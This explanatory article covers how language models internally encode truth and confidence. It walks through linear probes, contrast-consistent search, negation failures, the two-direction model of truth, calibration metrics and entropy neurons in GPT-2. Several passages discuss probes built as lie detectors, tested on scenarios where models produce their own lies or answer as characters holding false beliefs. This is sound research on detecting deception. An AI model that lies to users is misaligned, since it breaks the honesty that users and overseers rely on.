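# How language models encode truth and confidence internally

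## What does it mean to say a model encodes truth or confidence?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called hidden states or activations. Researchers can often use these numbers to tell whether a sentence the model has just processed is true, whether an answer is right, or how uncertain the next prediction will be. They usually describe this by saying that the model "encodes" truth or confidence. The word "encodes" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning is sometimes not evidence for another.

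*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins with the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The capital is Canberra, but a language model can produce the false sentence as fluently as a true one. The wording doesn't reveal the error, but the model's hidden states might. If they differ in some regular way between this sentence and "The capital of France is Paris", and between hundreds of other false and true sentences, a simple program could detect the error from the hidden states alone. The difference might still reflect falsehood, an unlikely pairing of words, or low certainty about what to write next. The model also might not use it when answering a question about Australia.

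### From text to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a vector of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is easy to study, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Larger models use vectors of several thousand numbers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers.

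Two components act in each layer. Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "Sydney" can come to hold information about "capital" and "Australia". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The next-token prediction depends only on the last token's vector at the last layer, so everything relevant to the prediction has to end up in that vector, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. For similar reasons, studies of truth usually take the hidden state at the last word of a statement or at its full stop, where it can include information from the whole statement.

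Both components add their output to the vector and leave what was there in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the hidden state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state once attention has added its share. This running sum is the residual stream. A component in layer 5 can add something along a particular direction and a component in layer 20 can respond to it, or nothing later may respond to it at all.

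Some of the later evidence concerns single neurons, which sit inside the MLP. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give its formula:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + \beta_{\text{in}}) + \beta_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the $W$ and $\beta$ terms are weights learned in training. A neuron is one entry of the inner vector $\sigma(\cdot)$. It computes a single number, its activation, from a weighted sum of the incoming hidden state, then multiplies its own column of $W_{\text{out}}$ by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore always adds along the same line, and only the amount varies.

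After the last layer the model normalises the vector:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation (the tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero) and applies a learned scale and shift. Many newer models skip the subtraction. The division matters more, because it holds the vector to a standard size: a component that adds a great deal along one direction shrinks everything else. The unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), then converts the normalised vector into one score per token, the logits $z_i$. Softmax turns these into probabilities:

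$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose only three tokens could follow "The capital of Australia is", with logits of 4 for Sydney, 3 for Canberra and 0 for Melbourne. Their probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Halving all three logits changes the probabilities to 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, so Sydney still leads, but by less. A network can therefore change how confident its output is without changing which token it ranks highest.

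### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. A researcher runs the model on, say, a thousand labelled statements and saves the hidden state for each at one layer and one token. The researcher then fits the classifier to most of these hidden states and tests it on the rest. The probe has no access to the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to work out whether a person believes a claim.

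A linear probe computes a weighted sum $w^\top h + b$ of the numbers in the hidden state and compares it with a threshold. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and "truth direction" usually means a $w$ that separates true statements from false ones. The simplest way to get one is to average the hidden states of each class and subtract:

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this method mass-mean probing in *The Geometry of Truth*. It requires fitting only the two averages. A natural threshold is the midpoint of the two averages after projecting both onto $w$. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses this threshold.

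The other common form is logistic regression, which searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log\sigma(w^\top h_i+b)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w^\top h_i+b)\big)\Big]+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this version. The label $y_i$ is 1 or 0, and $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bracket rewards the probe for giving each example's true label a high probability. The last term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. It is included because hidden states have thousands of dimensions while datasets often have only hundreds of examples, and a linear classifier with more dimensions than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

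Difference of means and logistic regression can return different directions from the same data. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and true statements average $(1, 0)$ while false ones average $(-1, 0)$. The difference of means is then $(2, 0)$. Suppose also that an unrelated feature, such as sentence length, spreads both classes along the diagonal, giving each a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. The best separating direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-)$, which is proportional to $(2, -1)$, so the classifier subtracts some of the second number to cancel the noise in the first. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression arrives at this corrected direction when both classes are bell-shaped with equal covariance and data are unlimited. The corrected direction is better for detecting truth, but the average hidden state moves along $(2, 0)$ from false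 statements to true ones, so $(2, 0)$ is the more sensible direction to push along when testing what the model does with truth.

### Scoring a signal

Most studies score a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes well but with the sign reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses it partly because it doesn't change when the scores are rescaled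 or the share of correct answers changes.

Calibration is a separate matter. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure the shortfall, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, sort predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| ,$$

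the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by how many predictions fall in each bin. Say a model gives ten answers, five at a confidence of 0.9, of which four are right, and five at 0.6, of which two are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.15.

A model that assigned 0.6 to all ten of those answers would have an ECE of zero, since six of the ten are right. But its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC would be 0.5, against 0.71 for the model with worse calibration. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models. The confidence they stated in words had about half the calibration error of a score based on agreement among sampled answers, but the agreement score separated right answers from wrong ones far better.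 A low ECE is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model registers its own errors.

### Four targets

What a probe detects depends on the labels its makers gave it, and studies in this area use at least four kinds.

**The truth of a statement** is a property of a declarative sentence that the model processes. Marks and Tegmark study only plain factual claims. They exclude "What country is Paris in? France", which has no truth value in their sense. They also exclude insincere statements such as "I like that plan", which involve deception, and false sentences that the model writes at a user's request, which involve compliance. They acknowledge that, with only simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish what is true from what most people believe.

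**The correctness of an answer** is a property of a question-answer pair. Cho and colleagues label an answer 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Like many others, they use paired examples, in which the model processes right and wrong answers that people supplied instead of writing its own. A probe can do well on this test but fail to catch the mistakes a model makes when it writes freely, because the supplied wrong answers may be ones the model would never have given.

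**The entropy of the output** needs no facts about Australia. It measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

In the three-token example, halving the logits raises the entropy from 0.64 to 0.88 (the maximum for three options is 1.10). Joshi and colleagues use a related measure, the probability of the top token. Entropy combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on Canberra as the answer may still split it between "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra". Semantic entropy is meant to exclude uncertainty about phrasing. To compute it, researchers sample many answers, group those with the same meaning, and take the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.61, however each answer is worded. Semantic entropy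 can be zero even when the model is wrong, as when every sampled answer is Sydney.

**Confidence expressed in words** is a property of the text. It may be a hedge ("I think", "possibly") or a rating. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy et al., 2026) studies the number or category a model gives when asked how sure it is.

All four properties can diverge in a single exchange. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "Sydney" and writes "Sydney, though I could be wrong". The claim is false and the answer incorrect, while the entropy is low and the wording doubtful. On an easier dataset, the labels would mostly match, and a probe for one property would be hard to distinguish from a probe for another. Papers also use the word "confidence" differently. Kumaran defines it as an estimate of the probability that a chosen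 answer is correct, Stolfo and colleagues measure it by output entropy, and Cho and colleagues use the word for the internal representation of correctness. Papers that seem to disagree about where confidence is located in a network may therefore have measured different things.

### Readable, low-dimensional, used

Even after we define the target, the statement "the model encodes truth along a direction" combines three separate claims: that a linear probe can read truth from the hidden states, that the signal occupies few dimensions, and that the model relies on that signal.

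Readability is the easiest property to show. The probe has to work on examples it was not fitted to and outperform simpler methods. Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the same kind of probe to random labels as a control. If the probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its success comes from its own flexibility. Another useful and demanding check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words of the input. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the question alone, how much a model's sampled answers would disagree. In nine of eleven tests on factual recall, a word-based classifier did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. If a linear probe fails, that doesn't show the information is absent, because it may be present in nonlinear form.

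A successful probe does not show that the signal is low-dimensional, because a linear probe with two classes always returns exactly one direction, whether the information lies along one dimension or is spread across fifty. To support the claim that the signal is low-dimensional, a researcher has to vary the number of dimensions. One test restricts the classifier to the best one, two, four or eight dimensions and finds where accuracy stops rising. Another removes the probe's direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and counts how many rounds it takes until a new probe does no better than chance. Either count may differ from the number of dimensions through which the signal affects the output.

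Whether the model uses the signal is a causal question, and answering it takes an intervention. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha w$. Erasing a single direction subtracts the hidden state's component along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

If the signal matters, changing it should change the answers in the predicted way, and by more than a random change of the same size does, while the text stays coherent. But as Barez and colleagues note, unchanged answers after erasure may only mean that the network holds a second copy of the information, and a successful push may work through side effects on other features. How well a probe can read information also doesn't predict whether the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that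 count objects, altering some hidden states changed nothing even though a probe could read the count from them, while altering others changed the answer even though a probe could read little from them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a language model's truth probe. The features the probe weighted most heavily were mostly not the ones that drove the answer.

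Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for when such a signal would count as a belief, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate, and the model should use it. It should also be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation do not both count as true, and uniform, so that the same representation serves for geography, arithmetic and every other subject. They do not require it to be low-dimensional, so a representation spread over hundreds of directions could meet the standards equally well, though it would be harder to find.

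## What is the evidence for a truth direction?

Research on truth in hidden states grew quickly after two papers appeared within a few months of each other. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones without using labels. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained an ordinary classifier on labelled sentences. Both methods looked promising. By the summer of 2023, two philosophers had shown that putting "not" into a sentence could make either method fail, and much of the later work on truth directions tries to explain why.

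### A classifier for labelled sentences

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 short statements, about half of them true, on animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Examples include the true statement "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" and the false statement "Alan Turing invented the power loom." They ran the statements through OPT 6.7b, a model from Facebook, and trained a small neural network to predict from the hidden states at one layer whether each statement was true, according to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). The network had three inner layers of 256, 128 and 64 neurons, so it could draw a curved boundary between true and false, and its success would not have shown that truth lies along a line. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so a classifier that had only learned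 facts about the training topics would fail.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, reports that the classifier reached 71% accuracy. The model itself reached only 53% when it was given five worked examples and asked directly whether each sentence was true. The review takes the gap as a sign that hidden states contain information about falsehood that the model doesn't fully use when it writes. That may be right, but 53% is barely better than guessing, so some of the gap probably comes from how badly a small model of that period handled true-or-false questions. The experiment also didn't involve lying, since the model only processed sentences it had not chosen to write.

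### Searching without labels

Burns and colleagues wanted a method that would work where nobody can supply labels, such as on questions that human raters can't answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same clear question.

CCS starts by answering every question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a text $x^+$ that ends in "Yes" and a text $x^-$ that ends in "No". The model processes both, and the researcher saves the hidden states $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ at the last token. The two vectors differ because one text is true and the other false, but they also differ because they end in different words. To remove the effect of the words, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector:

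$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^- .$$

A linear probe then converts each normalised vector into a probability that the text is true, $p = \sigma(\theta^\top\tilde\phi + b)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\Big].$$

The squared difference is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would let the probe output 0.5 for everything. The other term, the confidence loss, prevents this by penalising the smaller probability of each pair. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a pair of 0.5s and 1 for a pair of zeros.

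CCS uses no labels, so it can sort answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the groups and kept the better score, so the accuracy on a test set can't fall below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, which covered film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, common sense and reading comprehension. Leaving out T0, a model whose training data included nine of the ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Choosing the answer the model found more probable, with the threshold set so that predictions split evenly between the two answers, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on the true labels averaged 83.7%. CCS also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only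 on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS, which reads answers from the model's hidden states, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix may have misled the model's output without corrupting its hidden states. However, most of the other models weren't misled at all, and a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect to the wrong ones, so the drop may have come from an unfamiliar format. CCS accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it used hidden states from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that writes the answer.

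Of the six models, only GPT-J has the decoder-only design that most of today's language models share. CCS reached 61.7% accuracy on it, while logistic regression reached 78.1% on the same hidden states. So a linear probe could recover the answers from GPT-J, but logical consistency was often not enough to find the right direction.

### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked well on new topics, scoring between 69% and 97% accuracy. They then wrote negated versions of some test sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score roughly 50%.

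| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

At all three layers the classifier did worse than chance on negated facts. The final column gives its accuracy after Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, which was still poor. Results were similar for negated sentences about companies, with accuracy of 43% to 56% at first and 57% to 63% after extra training. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere.

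CCS did no better. They trained it on pairs made of a plain sentence and its negation, much as Burns and colleagues explain the method, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% even though the loss was very low. At the last layer, one probe gave an average probability of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to sentences with one, regardless of truth. This satisfies both terms of the loss, because the two probabilities add up to about 1 and the smaller is close to 0.

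The normalisation step meant to rule this out subtracts each group's average, which removes only the difference between the averages. The groups can still differ in other ways, such as in how widely their members scatter, and a nonlinear probe can exploit those differences. The figures above come from such a probe, with a hidden layer of 100 neurons, although Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results from the other versions they tried. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even if normalisation removes the grammatical difference, CCS will tend to find whatever difference is most prominent in what remains, which may not be knowledge.

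### Simple sentences and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark responded with much cleaner data. They built sentences from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y". They made an opposite of each template by inserting "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller", and they joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". As a harder test, they used three messier collections from earlier research, including Azaria and Mitchell's company statements. They ran the experiments on Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

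Marks and Tegmark took hidden states at the full stop and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. For the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false sentences from a single template formed visibly separate clusters, even though the directions were found without using the truth labels. Probes also transferred across topics. In these two models, a probe trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences correctly classified more than 95% of sentences that translate Spanish words, whether it used difference of means, logistic regression or CCS. The two kinds of sentence share almost no vocabulary, so particular words are unlikely to explain this result. Because they centred the hidden states by subtracting their average, the result is evidence about the direction but provides little evidence about whether a threshold also transfers.

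True sentences are often also probable, so a probe that seems to detect truth might detect only probability. Truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text correlated at 0.85 among the city statements and 0.95 among the Spanish translations. Negation reverses the correlation, to −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but scored below chance on some datasets where probable text tends to be false. Detecting probability alone therefore can't explain the transfer that Marks and Tegmark found with truth probes.

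Adding opposites to the training data improved the probes. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements did better on datasets about quite different topics than probes trained on "larger than" statements alone. For cities, most of the gain from adding negated sentences appeared on negated Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark suggested that models represent features such as "close association", like that between Beijing and China. This association is present in both the true sentence "Beijing is in China" and the false sentence "Beijing is not in China", so a probe trained on both kinds of sentence should be less likely to rely on it.

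On the two larger models, CCS worked about as well here as the supervised probes, although it had failed on plain sentences and their negations in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments. The experiments differ in the model, the sentences, the layer and the form of the probe, and neither paper tests the effect of each difference separately.

### Two directions

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the negation failure geometrically. They proposed that true and false statements separate along two directions. Along the general truth direction $t_G$, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain a negation. Along the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$, true affirmative statements lie on the same side as false negated ones.

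A simplified version of their model shows how the failure arises. Let truth $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let polarity $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything to do with topic and noise, the hidden state is

$$h = \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P ,$$

with $t_G$ and $t_P$ at right angles. The product $\tau p$ is +1 whenever the sentence would be true with the "not" taken out. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" therefore have the same position along $t_P$, as one would expect if the direction represented close association.

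If every training statement is affirmative, then $p = 1$ and the hidden state is always $\tau(t_G + t_P)$. The probe learns the direction $t_G + t_P$, because nothing in the data separates its two parts. A true negated statement has the hidden state $t_G - t_P$, and its score on the probe is

$$(t_G - t_P)^\top(t_G + t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2 .$$

With squared lengths of 1 for $t_G$ and 3 for $t_P$, the scores are as follows.

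| Statement | Truth | Polarity | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ | 4 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | $-t_G - t_P$ | −4 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | $-t_G + t_P$ | 2 |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If the squared lengths were equal, negated statements would all score 0 and the probe would do no better than chance. If $t_G$ were longer, the probe would classify negated statements correctly even though it was trained on none.

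By the same algebra, balancing the training data repairs the probe. When truth and polarity vary independently in that data, the difference of means points along $t_G + \bar p\,t_P$, where $\bar p$ is the average polarity. If there are also equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $\bar p$ is 0, the $t_P$ term vanishes, and the probe scores every true statement at 1 and every false one at −1. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that training on statements together with their opposites helps.

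It may also explain why adding negated sentences to the training data improved Levinstein and Herrmann's probes so little. They added 550 negated sentences to about 16,000 affirmative ones, which puts $\bar p$ at roughly 0.93. A difference-of-means probe would have learned nearly the same direction without them. Their probes were small neural networks, and accuracy did improve somewhat, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it suggests that they were right about the probes and that the hidden states could still have contained a usable general direction.

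Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in models from several families, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B. They learned the directions from short affirmative and negated statements on a limited range of topics. The resulting classifier correctly classified 94% of simple factual statements. They also report 93.8% accuracy (±1.5 points) on 52 scenarios in which a model produces its own lies after some preliminary context. Those scenarios differ from the training data much more than statements on a new topic would, so the result is good evidence that the direction isn't tied to the templates.

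A later paper that Bürger co-wrote, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), found less encouraging results. It prompted three models to answer as characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same character prompt. Balancing the training data for negation stops probes from relying on one feature that can correlate with truth, but they can still rely on others.

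### From layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues analyzed a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the city statements from Marks and Tegmark (1,594 affirmative and 1,594 negated), with 70% for training and the rest for testing.

Probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means their answers were reversed, as in the worked example. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled negation. Tests on affirmative statements alone would not have shown that layer 16 was a better choice than layer 6.

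To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states lies along each of the two directions:

| Layer | Along $t_G$ | Along $t_P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger share | smaller share, falling |

In the simplified model, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$. At layer 7 the share for $t_P$ is larger, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should be reversed on negated ones, as is observed. The two shares are equal at layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional subspace captures a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

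The early probes' AUROC near 0 on negated statements means that the early layers already separate sentences that pair Paris with France from sentences that pair Paris with Japan, but that "not" doesn't yet change the result. This doesn't quite fit the description of these probes as capturing mainly the polarity of the sentence, because a probe that detected only polarity would give all negated statements about the same score, and its AUROC on them would be near 0.5. Computing truth ($\tau$) from the pairing ($\tau p$) and the polarity ($p$) requires a multiplication, $\tau = (\tau p)\times p$. No purely linear step can perform it, so a network plausibly needs some further layers to do so. This reading is an inference from the geometry. The experiment shows the order in which the directions become prominent, but it doesn't trace the computation that links them.

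Marks and Tegmark had in fact seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B in 2023. In its early layers, affirmative and negated city statements separated in opposite directions. Further on the two directions were at right angles, and in later layers they lined up. In the two-direction model, the cosine of the angle between them (−1 for opposite directions, 0 for a right angle, 1 for the same direction) is

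$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2 + \lVert t_P\rVert^2},$$

which climbs from near −1 through 0 towards 1 as $t_G$ overtakes $t_P$. So two different models, which two groups studied with different methods, follow the same course. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth*, report something similar for a different comparison. Across four models and four datasets, the truth directions for statements with and without added context were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones.

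This evidence favours treating the two-dimensional picture as a stage that the models pass through, at least for short factual sentences in these models. Levinstein and Herrmann's results don't fit this account well. They took hidden states from layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, well after $t_G$ should have become dominant, and their classifiers still failed on negated facts. The choice of token probably doesn't explain the failure, since they tried both the last word and the full stop and found little difference. Their sentences were less uniform than the city templates and their probes weren't linear, and either difference could have worsened the results. LLaMA 30b may also never have got far past the stage at which the two directions compete.

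Other work suggests that models do differ in this respect. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have more consistent ones, especially under negation. Marks and Tegmark compared statements using "larger than" with statements using "smaller than". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two sets, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along a common direction. The number of dimensions that represent truth may even vary within a model. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) links this number in small models to what the model knows.

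Poulis and colleagues tested only four models, of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and measured the shares of variation for $t_G$ and $t_P$ in just one of them. Their results also changed with harder tasks and with instructions to judge correctness. For simple sentences, though, it is fairly clear that researchers should train a truth probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements and test it at many layers, because at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B the misleading direction accounts for almost four times as much of the variation as the general one.

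## How do single neurons raise and lower a model's confidence?

Researchers find truth directions by fitting probes to a model's hidden states, but a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the direction. Some research on confidence has instead started with a few neurons in GPT-2's last MLP that have unusual weights. Confidence here means low entropy in the next-token distribution, so a neuron that raises entropy lowers confidence.

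Stolfo and colleagues credit Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov with first noticing these neurons in 2023. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found them again while searching for neurons that recur across GPT-2 models, and named them entropy neurons. When they set one to a high activation, average entropy rose while the ranking of the tokens stayed largely the same. They warned that setting an activation by hand doesn't show how the model uses the neuron on ordinary text. In some cases, a higher activation lowered entropy. Stolfo and colleagues then worked out the mechanism and studied the neurons on ordinary text, and most later work builds on their account.

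### Large weights that barely move the logits

An entropy neuron has large output weights, so it can add a long vector to the residual stream. Yet that vector hardly changes the differences between logits. To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues took the cosine between a neuron's output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ and each token's row $w_U^{(t)}$ of the unembedding matrix, and computed the variance of these cosines across the vocabulary:

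$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_U^{(t)}\cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_U^{(t)}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right).$$

They used the variance because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a neuron adds 5 to logits of 4, 2 and 0, they become 9, 7 and 5, and the probabilities stay the same. A neuron with low LogitVar moves all the logits by similar amounts, so it has little direct effect on the output probabilities.

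In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues picked out six last-layer neurons with low LogitVar and large weights. The large weights suggest that these neurons matter, because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk them if the neurons did nothing useful.

The unembedding matrix explains how such a long vector can have so little direct effect. Singular value decomposition splits the hidden-state space into perpendicular directions, 768 of them in GPT-2 Small, and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the logits move for one unit of movement along that direction. Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th. That leaves about a dozen directions along which the hidden state can move a long way while the logits barely respond. They call these directions the effective null space. With $V_0$ as the matrix of these directions,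 the share of a neuron's output length that falls inside it is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top w_{\text{out}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}.$$

All six entropy neurons add their output almost entirely within this space.

Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, may help create the null space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open model, that differed only in whether training used dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so. They don't rule out entropy neurons in models trained without dropout.

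### The route through the normalisation

A vector in the null space still affects the output through the final normalisation, whose divisor is proportional to the hidden state's length once the mean is zero. Suppose the rest of the hidden state has length 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 11.2 at right angles to it. The total length becomes $\sqrt{10^2+11.2^2}\approx 15$, so the normalisation now divides everything by 1.5 times as much as before. The neuron's own contribution then disappears in the unembedding, and what remains is a set of logits 1.5 times smaller. (Some models also add a learned shift after the division, which this example leaves out.)

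| Token | Logit | Probability | Probability after dividing by 1.5 | Loss if this token is correct | Loss after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Second | 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 2.14 | 1.62 |
| Third | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 4.14 | 2.95 |

The ranking is the same, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.69. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

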